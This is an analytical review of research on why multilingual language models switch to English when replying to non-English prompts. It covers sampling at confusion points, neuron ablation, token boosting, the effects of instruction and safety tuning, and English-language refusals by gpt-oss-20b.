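An English reply to a Korean message doesn't show that the model worked in English. Dumas et al. and Lindsey et al. both changed the language of an answer without changing its meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar result from changing a small set of language features in the final layers. If the reply language can change while the meaning stays the same, a fault in the language signal alone could produce an English reply.

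Marwah and colleagues found that an irrelevant Hindi sentence led Llama 3.1 8B to answer English questions in Devanagari. It would be odd to conclude that the model had worked in Hindi, and an English reply to a Korean question is similarly weak evidence that a model worked in English. Even an English reasoning trace is text the model has written, and its language can differ from the one the model's internal representations resembled during writing.

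A lean towards English also doesn't by itself produce an English reply. In Wendler and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 passed through "flower" and still wrote "花". Larger tests show the same thing. Wu and colleagues found the English lean in Llama 3, including the 70B version, and Schut and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on Marchisio and colleagues' Korean prompts, the chat version of Llama 3 never kept to Korean, while the chat version of Llama 3.1 always did. Wu and Schut's teams measured the lean differently, so it may have been somewhat weaker in Llama 3.1, but it didn't prevent that model from replying in Korean.

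In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) used the tuned lens to compare replies by Llama 3 8B that kept to the user's language with replies that switched to another. The prompts were in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both groups, and the groups differed only in the final layers. English in the middle layers therefore doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes.

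The lean toward English could still influence which language a model switches to. If the path from concept to word is strongest for English, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model would tend to reply in English when the signal for Korean is weak or missing. A model with a different dominant language might default to that language, which would fit the Chinese replies of the Qwen2 version that researchers had trained to forget material. Such a default wouldn't explain why GPT-5.1 replied in Korean to English questions with Korean nouns, so signals in the prompt can also outweigh the default.

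The comparison of Llama 2, Baichuan-2 and the Japanese models suggests that the lean toward English comes from pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues had expected instruction tuning to increase it, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining text. But they found only small differences between base models and their tuned versions, much smaller than the changes during pretraining. If instruction tuning makes a model reply in English, it probably does so without making the middle layers much more English.

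## What happens at the word where a reply turns to English

A reply switches from the user's language to English at a particular token, which researchers call the confusion point. Sometimes this happens by chance, when several next tokens have similar probabilities and random sampling picks an English one. Chance can't explain why a model like Llama 3 answered nearly every Korean prompt in English. English was probably more likely than Korean from the start, though a single word in the prompt could often reverse that.

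### How the software draws a token

Whoever runs a model can adjust softmax, the formula that turns the scores of tokens into probabilities, with a number called the temperature (T):

probability of a token = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

A low temperature exaggerates the differences in probability between candidates, and a high one reduces them. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely candidate.

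Nucleus sampling then discards unlikely tokens. The software adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches a chosen threshold, p. It draws only from the tokens it has counted, which are called the nucleus.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

entropy = −sum of (probability × logarithm of probability)

It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

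A toy example from Marchisio and colleagues, in which a model continues "the quick brown", shows how these quantities interact. The scores are 0.75 for "fox", 0.20 for "dog", −0.10 for "cube", −0.20 for "狐狸" (Chinese for fox) and −0.30 for "after". The wrong-language word here is Chinese, but an English word gets into a Korean sentence in the same way. The table uses p = 0.75 and natural logarithms.

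| Temperature | Probability of "fox" | Probability of "狐狸" | Tokens in the nucleus | Chance of drawing "狐狸" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.5% | 3.3% | 1 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 55.9% | 8.4% | 3 | 0% | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 36.5% | 14.1% | 4 | 16.2% | 1.52 |
| 2.0 | 27.6% | 17.1% | 4 | 20.5% | 1.59 |

At a temperature of 1, the top three words, all English, total 73.1%, just short of the 75% threshold, so the nucleus also includes the Chinese word. The software then drops "after" and rescales the remaining probabilities, which raises the Chinese word's chance from 14.1% to 16.2%.

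### Nine confusion points in Command R

Marchisio and colleagues tested whether real errors look like this by having Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts at a temperature of 0.7, with 100 tokens per reply. Five replies contained unwanted English, with nine confusion points in total. The average entropy was 1.228 at those nine points and 0.356 at the other 1,491. The nucleus held an average of 3.56 tokens at the confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere. In one reply, the English word "called" was only the third most likely candidate, but it had a 22.1% chance and the software drew it.

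The higher uncertainty was limited to the confusion points. Elsewhere, the five faulty replies had an average entropy of 0.337, slightly lower than the 0.365 in the ten clean ones.

Nine points from one model in one language are a small sample. Entropy can also be high when no English word is likely, since several Chinese words often fit. The study doesn't report how many equally uncertain points led to no error.

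### Why one English token leads to more

Once the software has drawn an English token, that token becomes part of the text the model continues. In most training text an English word is followed by another English word, so the probability of English rises at the next step. Earlier text in another language has the opposite effect. When Command R wrote "would" in the middle of a Korean sentence, after a paragraph of Korean, it immediately returned to Korean.

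At the start of a reply, only the prompt can steer the model toward the prompt's language. If the first word is "The", almost any natural continuation is in English, and each further English word makes more English likelier. The first token therefore has more influence than any other on whether the whole reply is in English.

A rough calculation shows that models sample English tokens by chance too rarely to explain the models that reply in English most often. Nine confusion points in 1,500 tokens is a rate of 0.6% per token, so if the first token carried the same risk, about six replies in 1,000 would open in English by chance. But in the 2024 benchmark, only 2.3% of the lines Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote in answer to Korean prompts were in Korean. Marchisio and colleagues ran that test at a temperature of 0.3, which suppresses unlikely tokens, so English must have been the model's most probable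 choice at or near the beginning of nearly every reply.

### What temperature changes and what it doesn't

If stray words appear by chance, raising the temperature should produce more of them, and for Command R it did. The word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% at a temperature of 0 to 94.2% at 0.7 and 86.5% at 1. The rate for Japanese dropped from 96.9% to 74.5% and for Chinese from 95.9% to 74.7%, but for Arabic only from 97.6% to 95.9%. The line-level pass rate fell only from 98.8% to 96.8%.

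Even at a temperature of 0, nearly 3% of the replies with no lines in the wrong language contained an English word. A model always picks the most likely token at that setting, so English was the top candidate in those places.

Lowering the temperature can't help when a model is already more likely to reply in English. Suppose a reply to a Korean prompt can open with only two tokens, an English one with a probability of 60% and a Korean one with 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the English token's probability rises to 69%, and at 0 it is 100%.

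Marchisio and colleagues' test of beam search also supports this. Beam search keeps several partial replies at once and continues those with the highest overall probability, so it depends less on any single choice. When English prompts asked for another language, keeping ten partial replies instead of one reduced Command R's line-level pass rate from 74.1% to 68.4%, meaning more replies were in the wrong language. Stray words became slightly rarer within lines that were in the right language.

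### Replacing one token in Llama 3

Nie and colleagues tested how much the confusion point matters by changing it. In each faulty reply from the chat version of Llama 3 8B, they replaced the first wrong-language token with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model had produced for the same prompt. The average line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. It rose from 11% to 62% for Vietnamese, but only from 23% to 45% for Korean.

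Replacing one token with a token in the right language often keeps Llama 3 replying in that language, but in many replies the model still returns to English. The replacement would have fixed nearly all the replies if each had turned to English because of a single unlucky token, and few of them if the model had strongly favoured English at every step. The multilingually tuned version itself scored 96.8%.

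### Switching off 100 neurons

Faulty replies differ from successful ones in the final layers, where tokens of the user's language fail to overtake the English ones. To find what keeps English ahead there, Nie and colleagues scored individual neurons. A neuron in this sense is a unit that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, in an amount that depends on the text so far. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of them in each layer. The score compares the probability of the token at the confusion point with and without the neuron's contribution:

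importance = log(probability with the neuron) − log(probability without it)

The neurons with the highest scores were concentrated in the final layers. Most of them had become much less important in the multilingually tuned version, but a few had not, and those probably help with meaning as well as language.

This suggested a way to choose which neurons to switch off. Nie and colleagues tried three rules, each time setting the activity of 100 neurons to zero. The table gives the percentage of lines in the right language. The averages cover 14 languages and exclude English.

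| Neurons switched off | Average | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Most often among the important ones | 35.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 |
| Highest total importance | 67.1 | 80.6 | 33.3 |
| Largest drop in importance after multilingual tuning | 77.8 | 89.4 | 40.3 |
| None, but multilingually tuned | 97.9 | 93.8 | 100.0 |

Removing a tiny part of the network more than doubled the share of correct lines. Removing it didn't teach Llama 3 any Korean or Chinese, so the model could already write both languages, but something in its last layers was interfering.

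The edited model came within ten percentage points of the tuned one in only four of the 14 languages, and in Korean it still wrote most lines in the wrong language. These figures don't support Nie and colleagues' description of the edited model as on par with the tuned one for most languages.

The side effects were small on average. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 98.4% to 98.2% on classifying reviews as positive or negative. XNLI accuracy changed more in some languages, falling from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and rising from 46% to 52% in Turkish.

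The experiment shows where in the model the fault is, but not when in training it arose. Nie and colleagues compared only chat models, so the neurons that favour English could have begun to do so in pretraining or in instruction tuning. Multilingual tuning weakened these neurons, which shows only that tuning can change them.

### How the prompt moves the reply language

Adding one word to the prompt can reduce wrong-language replies more than the neuron editing. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) asked the chat version of Llama 3 8B to summarize news articles in eight languages. When the prompt was the Korean for "Please summarize the text" followed by a Korean article, the model answered in the wrong language 99.6% of the time. Adding "한국어로" ("in Korean") lowered the rate to 27.3%.

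In Russian the same change reduced wrong-language summaries from 92.5% to 2.9%, in Hindi from 98.5% to 0.4% and in French from 40.6% to 0.2%. One explicit word was evidently a stronger signal of the expected language than an entire Korean article. Llama 3 could follow the instruction, so it had detected the Korean, but it seems to have treated the language of a message as weak evidence about the language of the reply. Other models don't do this. Qwen3 4B, for example, made no such errors even with the plain prompts.

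Worked examples have less predictable effects. Marchisio and colleagues put one earlier exchange, in a language other than the expected one, before each prompt to Command R. When English prompts asked for a reply in another language, the example raised the line-level pass rate from 68.1% to 82.9%, apparently because it showed the model how to follow such an instruction. When users wrote in one language and expected a reply in the same language, the example lowered the rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. For English prompts in this second setting, the rate fell from 99.5% to 5.5%.

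*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* systematically varied the language of the examples, with four examples per prompt and six models of up to four billion parameters. Examples in Latin-script languages caused more wrong-language replies than examples in other scripts. Similarity between the examples' language and the expected reply language made little difference. The results don't show an effect specific to English, and larger models may behave differently.

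Many developers write their system prompts in English, which could also cue the model to reply in English. None of these experiments compared English and Korean system prompts on the same Korean request, so the size of that effect is unknown. The closest evidence, from Marwah and colleagues, suggests that an English system prompt doesn't guarantee English replies. Their instructions and questions were both in English, but one irrelevant Hindi sentence still moved most of Llama 3.1 8B's replies into Hindi script, often with correct answers.

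The effect of a foreign passage also depends on the language. When Marwah and colleagues replaced the Hindi sentence with a Chinese one, Llama 3.1 8B wrote no Chinese characters. This might be because Meta officially supports Hindi but not Chinese for this model, although Llama 3.2 3B hardly ever switched even though Meta supports Hindi for it too. Repeating the Hindi sentence three times left Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong answers almost unchanged, so the amount of foreign text doesn't seem to matter.

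### Boosting tokens of the right language

Ukarapol and colleagues' own remedy changes the token scores just before sampling, without changing the model. It adds 5 points to every token in the expected language's script, and to numbers and special characters. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the odds of those tokens against all others by exp(5), or about 148. If a Korean token had a probability of 1% and an English one had 99%, the Korean token would rise to 60%. All Korean tokens get the same boost, so their ranking doesn't change.

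With boosting, wrong-language summaries fell to 0.1% in Russian and 10.4% in Korean. The fair comparison is with the 2.9% and 27.3% for prompts that named the language, not the 92.5% and 99.6% for plain prompts. Ukarapol and colleagues must have combined boosting with prompts that named the language, or something equivalent, because the boosted French summaries were in the wrong language only 0.2% of the time. Boosting alone can hardly favour French over English, since both use the same alphabet.

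Some of the remaining Korean errors are probably not real. Only about 3.5% of the tokens in the boosted Korean summaries were in the wrong language. If a tenth of the summaries had been wholly in English, that share would have been more than twice as high. The language-identification software may have misjudged some summaries that were mostly in Korean.

A second version of the method intervenes only when the probabilities of the best token in the expected script and the best token outside it are less than 80 percentage points apart, and then it practically forbids the other scripts. It worked about as well as constant boosting, so the slips that remained after the prompt had named the language mostly happened where no English token was close to certain, much like the confusion points in Command R. Boosting corrects a choice between candidates the model already has, so it would do little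 for a model that couldn't write Korean. It also doesn't show which stage of training put English ahead.

Constant boosting causes problems when the reply needs foreign words. When the boost was too strong, Llama 3 spelled the English abbreviation "UNODC" (the UN's drugs and crime office) in Thai letters. On Qwen3 4B, which had no language errors to correct, boosting lowered the ROUGE-L score (a measure of overlap with a reference summary) for Hindi summaries from 21.8 to 16.6.

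### Training only at the confusion point

Choo and colleagues changed the model itself, but only where it goes wrong. Their method, token-level policy optimization, works in four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, and software finds the first token in the wrong language. If there is none, the method skips the reply.
2. The software lists the 16 most probable tokens at that point.
3. The model continues each of them for three more tokens, which shows whether it leads to the wrong language.
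4. Training lowers the probability of the candidates that do and raises the others, in proportion to how probable they already were.

They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and two other small models. When English didn't count as an error, the share of clean replies rose from 96.7% to 99.2%, and average accuracy on other tasks barely changed (58.4% before, 58.1% after). This result concerns intrusions from third languages, such as Ukrainian words in a Korean reply, so we can learn little from it about switches to English.

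When English counted as an error, clean replies rose from 63.3% to 77.6%, but accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.2%. Choo and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to suppressing English, because much of the models' knowledge is stored in it. Ordinary training on complete replies did worse on both measures, with 47.2% clean replies and 50.7% accuracy.

The method was best at removing isolated English words. On the benchmark's prompts in the user's own language, clean replies rose from 83.5% to 96.4%. On English prompts that asked for another language, they rose from 43.9% to 57.3%, but the share of clean words hardly changed (78.1% before, 78.7% after), which suggests that many long English passages remained. All the training prompts were in the user's language, so the models were never trained to answer an English prompt in Korean. On mathematics problems with an English question but instructions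 in the user's language, the share of clean words did rise, from 77.2% to 89.6%.

In a separate test, Choo and colleagues trained on eight candidate tokens at a time, three of them in the wrong language. The training also lowered the probabilities of seven other wrong-language tokens that it hadn't included. The tokens of a language therefore appear to share a common signal inside the model, since suppressing three of them shouldn't have weakened the rest if each were independent. A shared signal would also explain how Nie and colleagues could shift whole replies by switching off 100 neurons.

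## What training experiments show about instruction tuning

Instruction tuning on mostly English examples can make a chat model reply in English even when its base model replied in the user's language. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are the clearest cases. Including a small share of non-English examples usually prevents this, and some models keep replying in the user's language even without them. Pretraining seems to affect how easily tuning can make a model switch to English.

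### How little non-English text Llama 2 saw

The table shows the percentage of Llama 2's pretraining text in each language of the 2024 benchmark. These are Meta's figures, which *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) reproduces. The table also gives the line-level pass rates, in percent, that Marchisio and colleagues measured for the 70B model before and after Meta tuned it for chat.

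| Language | Share of pretraining text | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| German | 0.17 | 92.9 | 59.0 |
| French | 0.16 | 96.5 | 87.7 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Russian | 0.13 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Chinese | 0.13 | 93.6 | 10.5 |
| Italian | 0.11 | 98.0 | 72.0 |
| Japanese | 0.10 | 100.0 | 7.0 |
| Portuguese | 0.09 | 95.8 | 91.0 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08 | 98.0 | 17.0 |
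| Korean | 0.06 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Indonesian | 0.03 | 91.9 | 62.0 |
| Arabic | under 0.005 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| Hindi | under 0.005 | 98.9 | 1.0 |
| Turkish | under 0.005 | 98.7 | 33.0 |

The base model stayed in Arabic every time, even though Arabic was too rare to appear in Meta's list. Even a tiny share of two trillion tokens is a lot of text. Korean's 0.06%, for example, is about 1.2 billion tokens if Korean documents are of average length.

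As with German and Italian, the chat model's scores don't follow the languages' shares of the training data. Spanish and Chinese had equal shares, but the model replied to Spanish prompts in Spanish far more often than it replied to Chinese prompts in Chinese. Script doesn't explain this, since the model did well in Russian, which uses Cyrillic, and badly in Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters. The benchmark's prompts differ somewhat between languages, but the base model did well on all of them.

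English made up 93.69% of GPT-3's pretraining documents, a larger share than in Llama 2's, and Korean made up only 0.02%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model in the same family, answered every Korean prompt in the benchmark in Korean. This is only weak evidence that English-heavy pretraining needn't lead to English replies, because OpenAI may have changed the mix of languages in the pretraining data between the two models.

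### Base models compared with their chat versions

Marchisio and colleagues made the same comparison for four models. The averages below cover Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The two versions in each row have the same pretraining and size, and they answered the same prompts. They differ in everything the developer did after pretraining, which for Llama 2 included instruction tuning, preference tuning and safety tuning. The comparison therefore shows that Llama's English replies arose after pretraining, but not at which stage.

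Comparing rows is less informative, because Meta and Cohere used different pretraining text as well as different tuning data. Marchisio and colleagues infer from the fall in the Llama models that Meta's instruction data was mostly English. That is plausible, but they didn't examine the data.

The choice of languages also makes the fall look larger. Over all 15 languages, Llama 2 dropped from 97.5% to 48.3% and Llama 3 from 94.8% to 46.0%, but in Spanish, tuning raised Llama 3 from 96.6% to 98.3%.

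### Tuning one base model in different ways

To test whether the language of the tuning data matters, Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Command R twice. One run used only English data, first for instruction tuning and then for preference tuning. The other added multilingual examples, mostly machine-translated, which made up about 10% of the instruction data and half of the preference data.

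Both runs started from the same base model and included the same English instruction data. One run also included multilingual examples, so it had slightly more data in total. The table shows line-level pass rates in per cent. In the last column, an English prompt asked for a reply in another language.

| Version of Command R | Average, 15 languages | Arabic | Korean | Italian | English prompt, other language requested |
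|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 74.0 | 1.1 |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 54.1 | 66.7 | 96.0 | 78.3 |
| The same, then English preference tuning | 74.3 | 54.4 | 65.0 | 95.0 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 78.2 |
| The same, then multilingual preference tuning | 98.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.4 |

English instruction tuning lowered the average pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%. The rate fell in eight languages, by as much as 41 points in Arabic, and rose in the other seven. English examples would have taught the base model to answer prompts instead of translating them, which may be why Italian improved. They also seem to have taught it to answer in English, which outweighed that benefit in Arabic and Korean.

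The last column shows that a model can learn to follow instructions like "Reply in French" from English examples alone. The base model almost never did so, but English instruction tuning raised its score to 78.3%, and adding multilingual examples made no further difference. This skill is evidently separate from inferring the reply language from the prompt, which Command R got worse at after training on English-only data.

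Preference tuning also made stray English words more common in replies that were otherwise in the right language. After the English run, 90.9% of such replies contained no stray English words, compared with 98.7% for the base model. The figure was 93.4% after the multilingual run, so multilingual examples didn't prevent the problem. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may raise the relative probability of tokens that are rare in its data, but they didn't test this.

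### How few non-English examples are enough

Kew and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of multilingual data that works. They tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,200 conversations, at first all in English. They then replaced 200 English conversations with Spanish ones, another 200 with Russian ones, and so on through German, Chinese and French. The total stayed at 3,200, so more data couldn't explain any improvement.

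Each version was tested on 300 everyday prompts, translated into each test language. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded how helpful the replies were on a six-point scale, and a reply in the wrong language automatically received the lowest grade. The scores therefore reflect both the language of the replies and their quality.

Adding the first 200 Spanish conversations, about 6% of the data, brought the largest gain. Scores levelled off after the Russian conversations were added. Languages missing from the tuning data, such as Bulgarian and Korean, gained about as much as the languages in it. The Spanish conversations can't have taught the model Bulgarian, so they probably taught it to reply in the language of the prompt. English examples alone are consistent with both that rule and always replying in English, and a few Spanish examples rule out the second.

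The Spanish and Russian conversations might also have helped by introducing new subjects. Kew and colleagues tested this by replacing them with translations of the English ones, and found no significant difference. They also repeated the main experiment with Llama 2 70B, Falcon 7B and Llama 3 8B. In all three models, English-only tuning fell short, and tuning on two or three languages was enough.

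Multilingual tuning couldn't make up for missing pretraining text. Llama 2 7B's replies in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic passed as the right language but were mostly nonsense. Adding languages didn't consistently improve results in any language on multiple-choice questions, where the model only picks a letter. This suggests that the extra conversations changed how the model replied but added little to what it knew.

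Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared English and multilingual training sets of equal size. They machine-translated 52,000 English examples into eight languages, then trained one set of models on the English examples and another on 52,000 drawn at random from all nine languages. To isolate the effect of reply language, they graded every reply twice, once ignoring its language and once giving zero if it was in the wrong one. The gap between the two grades was by far the largest for the English-only models, which did reasonably well in Spanish and French but mostly very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese.

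The smallest number of non-English examples shown to help comes from *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). Google's PaLM 2, tuned on several thousand examples, followed instructions in other languages much better when just 40 of those examples, about 1%, were not in English. PaLM 2 hardly ever replied in the wrong language to begin with, so the improvement must have been mainly in the quality of the replies, and the result doesn't show that 40 examples are enough to stop a model from replying in English.

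*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) swaps the credit for two findings. Kew and colleagues showed that two or three languages are needed to elicit replies in the right language, and Shaham and colleagues reported the result with 40 examples.

### When English-only tuning does little harm

Shaham and colleagues tuned 12 versions of PaLM 2, each in a single language, and tested them in the other languages. They checked 240 replies by hand, and 239 were in the language of the prompt. They suggest that PaLM 2 replied in the prompt's language because its pretraining was more multilingual than that of the Llama models.

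Few of those replies test English-only tuning, though. For each prompt language, the researchers drew 20 replies at random from the versions tuned in other languages, so only about 20 of the 220 replies to non-English prompts would have come from the English version. The researchers also looked through the replies more generally and report that the models consistently answered in the prompt's language, but they give no separate count for the English version.

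Llama 2 can also keep replying in the user's language after English-only tuning, under some conditions. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (Chirkova and Nikoulina, 2024) varied the data and the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the model. At a moderate rate and with 15,000 English examples, Llama 2 13B usually replied in the user's language. At a rate ten times higher, it drifted into English. With only 1,000 English examples, it drifted into English at every rate tested.

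The next table shows how people rated the language of the replies, where 2 means always right. The ratings cover 30 prompts each in French, Portuguese and Russian. TowerBase is Llama 2 7B with additional pretraining on text in ten languages.

| Starting model | Tuning data | Right language (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 English examples | 1.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15,000 English examples | 1.87 |
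| Llama 2 13B | 15,000 English examples plus translations | 1.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15,000 English examples | 1.71 |
| TowerBase 7B | 15,000 English examples | 1.89 |
| TowerBase 7B | 15,000 English examples plus translations | 1.92 |

Using a larger set of English examples helped more than adding translations. The two English sets also differ in content, so size may not be the only reason. Kew and colleagues' 3,200 conversations are closer to the small set, which may be partly why they found a second language necessary and Chirkova and Nikoulina did not.

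The choice of test languages probably matters too. French, Portuguese and Russian are among the languages in which Meta's chat version of Llama 2 did best, with pass rates of 88% to 91%. The experiment doesn't show that Llama 2 would have replied in Korean or Arabic, where Meta's version almost always failed.

*Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested older models that summarize news and answer questions. After English-only training, lowering the learning rate almost eliminated English output for inputs in other languages. Higher rates usually gave slightly better results in English, so a developer who tested only in English could choose a higher rate without noticing that it makes the model worse at responding in other languages.

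### Does tuning matter more than pretraining?

The argument that tuning is the more important cause has four steps:

1. A chat model has the same pretraining as its base model, so any difference between them comes from later training.
2. Llama 2 and Llama 3 kept to the prompt's language as base models but often replied in English as chat models.
3. When researchers control the tuning data, English-only examples tend to increase English replies, and a few examples in other languages prevent most of them.
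4. Tuning therefore matters more than pretraining.

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question at all. It could follow a Korean question with three more Korean questions, and the benchmark would count this as a pass. Llama 2's 98.5% shows that it continues text in the prompt's language, but not that it would answer in that language.

Command R's base model, which had no instruction tuning, nearly always answered in the right language once five worked examples had made clear that it should answer. But the examples presumably paired each question with an answer in the same language, so the model may have picked up the rule from them. Marchisio and colleagues didn't report this test for Llama. Kew and colleagues' results suggest that Llama would have done similarly well. They tuned Llama 2 on 200 Spanish conversations, which are far too few to teach it to write answers in Korean,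 so it must have acquired most of that ability in pretraining.

The size of the effect varies between models, which is a bigger problem for the argument. On the six languages used for Llama, English-only tuning lowered Command R's average from 85.9% to 65.0%, while Llama 2's fell from 98.5% to 6.0%. If English tuning data were the whole explanation, the two drops should be more similar.

The difference may come from the scale of Meta's preference tuning, which used about a million comparisons, or from the training settings, since Chirkova and Nikoulina's results show that the same kind of English data can do little or much damage depending on the settings. But nobody outside Meta has repeated Llama 2's full tuning with some of the English examples replaced. The closest evidence is the multilingually tuned version of Llama 3 8B that Nie and colleagues used for comparison, which rarely replied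 in the wrong language. This shows that tuning can fix the problem in Llama 3, but not what caused it.

The third objection is that pretraining may determine how easily a model falls back on English. Two results support this: PaLM 2 resisted falling back on English, and the same tuning process left Llama 2's Spanish replies almost intact but nearly eliminated its Chinese ones. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* also reports that English-only training made Qwen2 answer mostly in Chinese, while Llama 2 continued to answer in the language of the question after the same training.

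However, multilingual pretraining doesn't reliably prevent a model from answering in the wrong language. Chen and colleagues' experiments included BLOOM, whose pretraining text was fairly balanced between languages, and the versions tuned on English also tended to make this mistake. The largest BLOOM they tested had about seven billion parameters, so PaLM 2's size may partly explain its resistance.

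Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth doesn't follow. To show that tuning matters more than pretraining, an experiment would have to vary both and compare the effects. Chirkova and Nikoulina's table comes closest to this, and in it pretraining had the larger effect. Additional multilingual pretraining raised the 7B model's score by 0.18, while adding translations to the tuning data raised scores by 0.03 and 0.09. These differences are small, and all the scores were already near the maximum.

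Post-training made Llama 2 and Llama 3 reply in English to prompts in other languages, most likely because the post-training data was mostly in English. How strongly such data affects a model depends on its pretraining, the amount of data and the training settings.

### Evidence from newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that models learn from their tuning data whether to reply in the language of the prompt. *CC-Tuning* (2025) compared several ways of tuning models on multilingual data. Replies in the wrong language were common only with the method whose training examples often paired a question in one language with an answer in another.

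*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the same effect with Greek in place of English. The original models never reasoned in Greek when asked a Greek question. After tuning only on examples with Greek reasoning, a model did not reason in English in any of 1,000 test cases, even when the prompt told it to. The researchers then retrained it on examples whose reasoning matched the language of the question, and it reasoned in Greek for 98% of the Greek questions and in English for all 1,900 English ones.

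A model can learn to keep to a language even if its training examples contain some English. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), a few per cent of the translated reasoning text still contained English. The model trained on it kept to the intended language in 98.4% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the language, so it didn't reproduce the exceptions at the same rate.

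Fine-tuning on English-only data can make a model less likely to reply in the language of the question. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on English refusal examples cut the share of answers in the question's language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The share barely changed for English and Spanish.

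None of these studies compares the base and chat versions of one of the strongest models of 2026. Outside researchers can't make this comparison for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because these companies don't release the base versions. It is also unclear how well the effect of a small amount of multilingual data lasts through the long reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. *Cross-lingual Collapse* points out that neither Kew's team nor Shaham's tested this.

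For low-resource languages, the cause is even harder to determine. *CURE-Med* (2026) tested models on medical questions and scored the correctness and the language of their answers separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the question's language only 1.90% of the time for Amharic and 2.15% for Yoruba, although a fair number of its answers were correct. Either too little Amharic in pretraining or tuning data with no Amharic examples could produce this result.

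## Whether safety tuning causes refusals in English

At least one chat model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, responds in English when it refuses a harmful request, almost regardless of the user's language. Safety tuning is the most likely cause, because the model nearly always uses the same English sentence. OpenAI may have intended this, or it may be a side effect of English training examples. Llama 3.1 refuses in the user's language, so safety tuning doesn't have to produce English refusals.

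### One English sentence for 11 other languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested seven open models on RefusEU, a collection of harmful prompts in 12 European languages. Two Llama 3.1 models replied in the language of the prompt at least 99.8% of the time in every language. Two Qwen2.5 models and two Mistral models averaged about 96% or more, although one Mistral model dropped to 60% in Slovenian.

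The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which replied in German to 1% of the German prompts, in Spanish to 2% of the Spanish ones and in Czech to 24% of the Czech ones. Across the 11 languages other than English, it replied in the prompt's language just under 10% of the time on average. It almost always gave the same English reply: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

Failure to recognize harm can't be the reason, since at most 2% of the model's replies in any language were harmful. The model's weakness in the user's language doesn't explain the pattern either, because it replied in German far less often than in Czech, even though the study classes German as a high-resource language and Czech as a low-resource one.

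The study doesn't give the language of gpt-oss-20b's replies to harmless prompts, so its English refusals could be part of a general tendency to reply in English. That tendency probably wouldn't make every refusal use the same wording, so the fixed sentence most likely comes from safety tuning.

### What developers have published about reply language

A developer could have chosen such a sentence on purpose. The best evidence of that would be a written rule.

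When Meta released Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues wrote that testing so far had been in English. They told developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before using the chat model in a product. In one of the training examples they print, a user asks the model for a brutal "roast" with swearing, and the reply begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request."

Meta's statement describes the limits of its testing and isn't an instruction for the model to use English. If anything, it makes it more plausible that the English refusals are accidental, because a team that tests only in English won't notice that the model also responds to Korean requests with refusals in English.

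Meta later extended its safety work to more languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 family as an example of safety training and testing in several languages. That fits the results for Llama 3.1 on RefusEU.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, "guideline", where context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a message in Korean could override a default of replying in English, though this is an inference and not one of OpenAI's examples.

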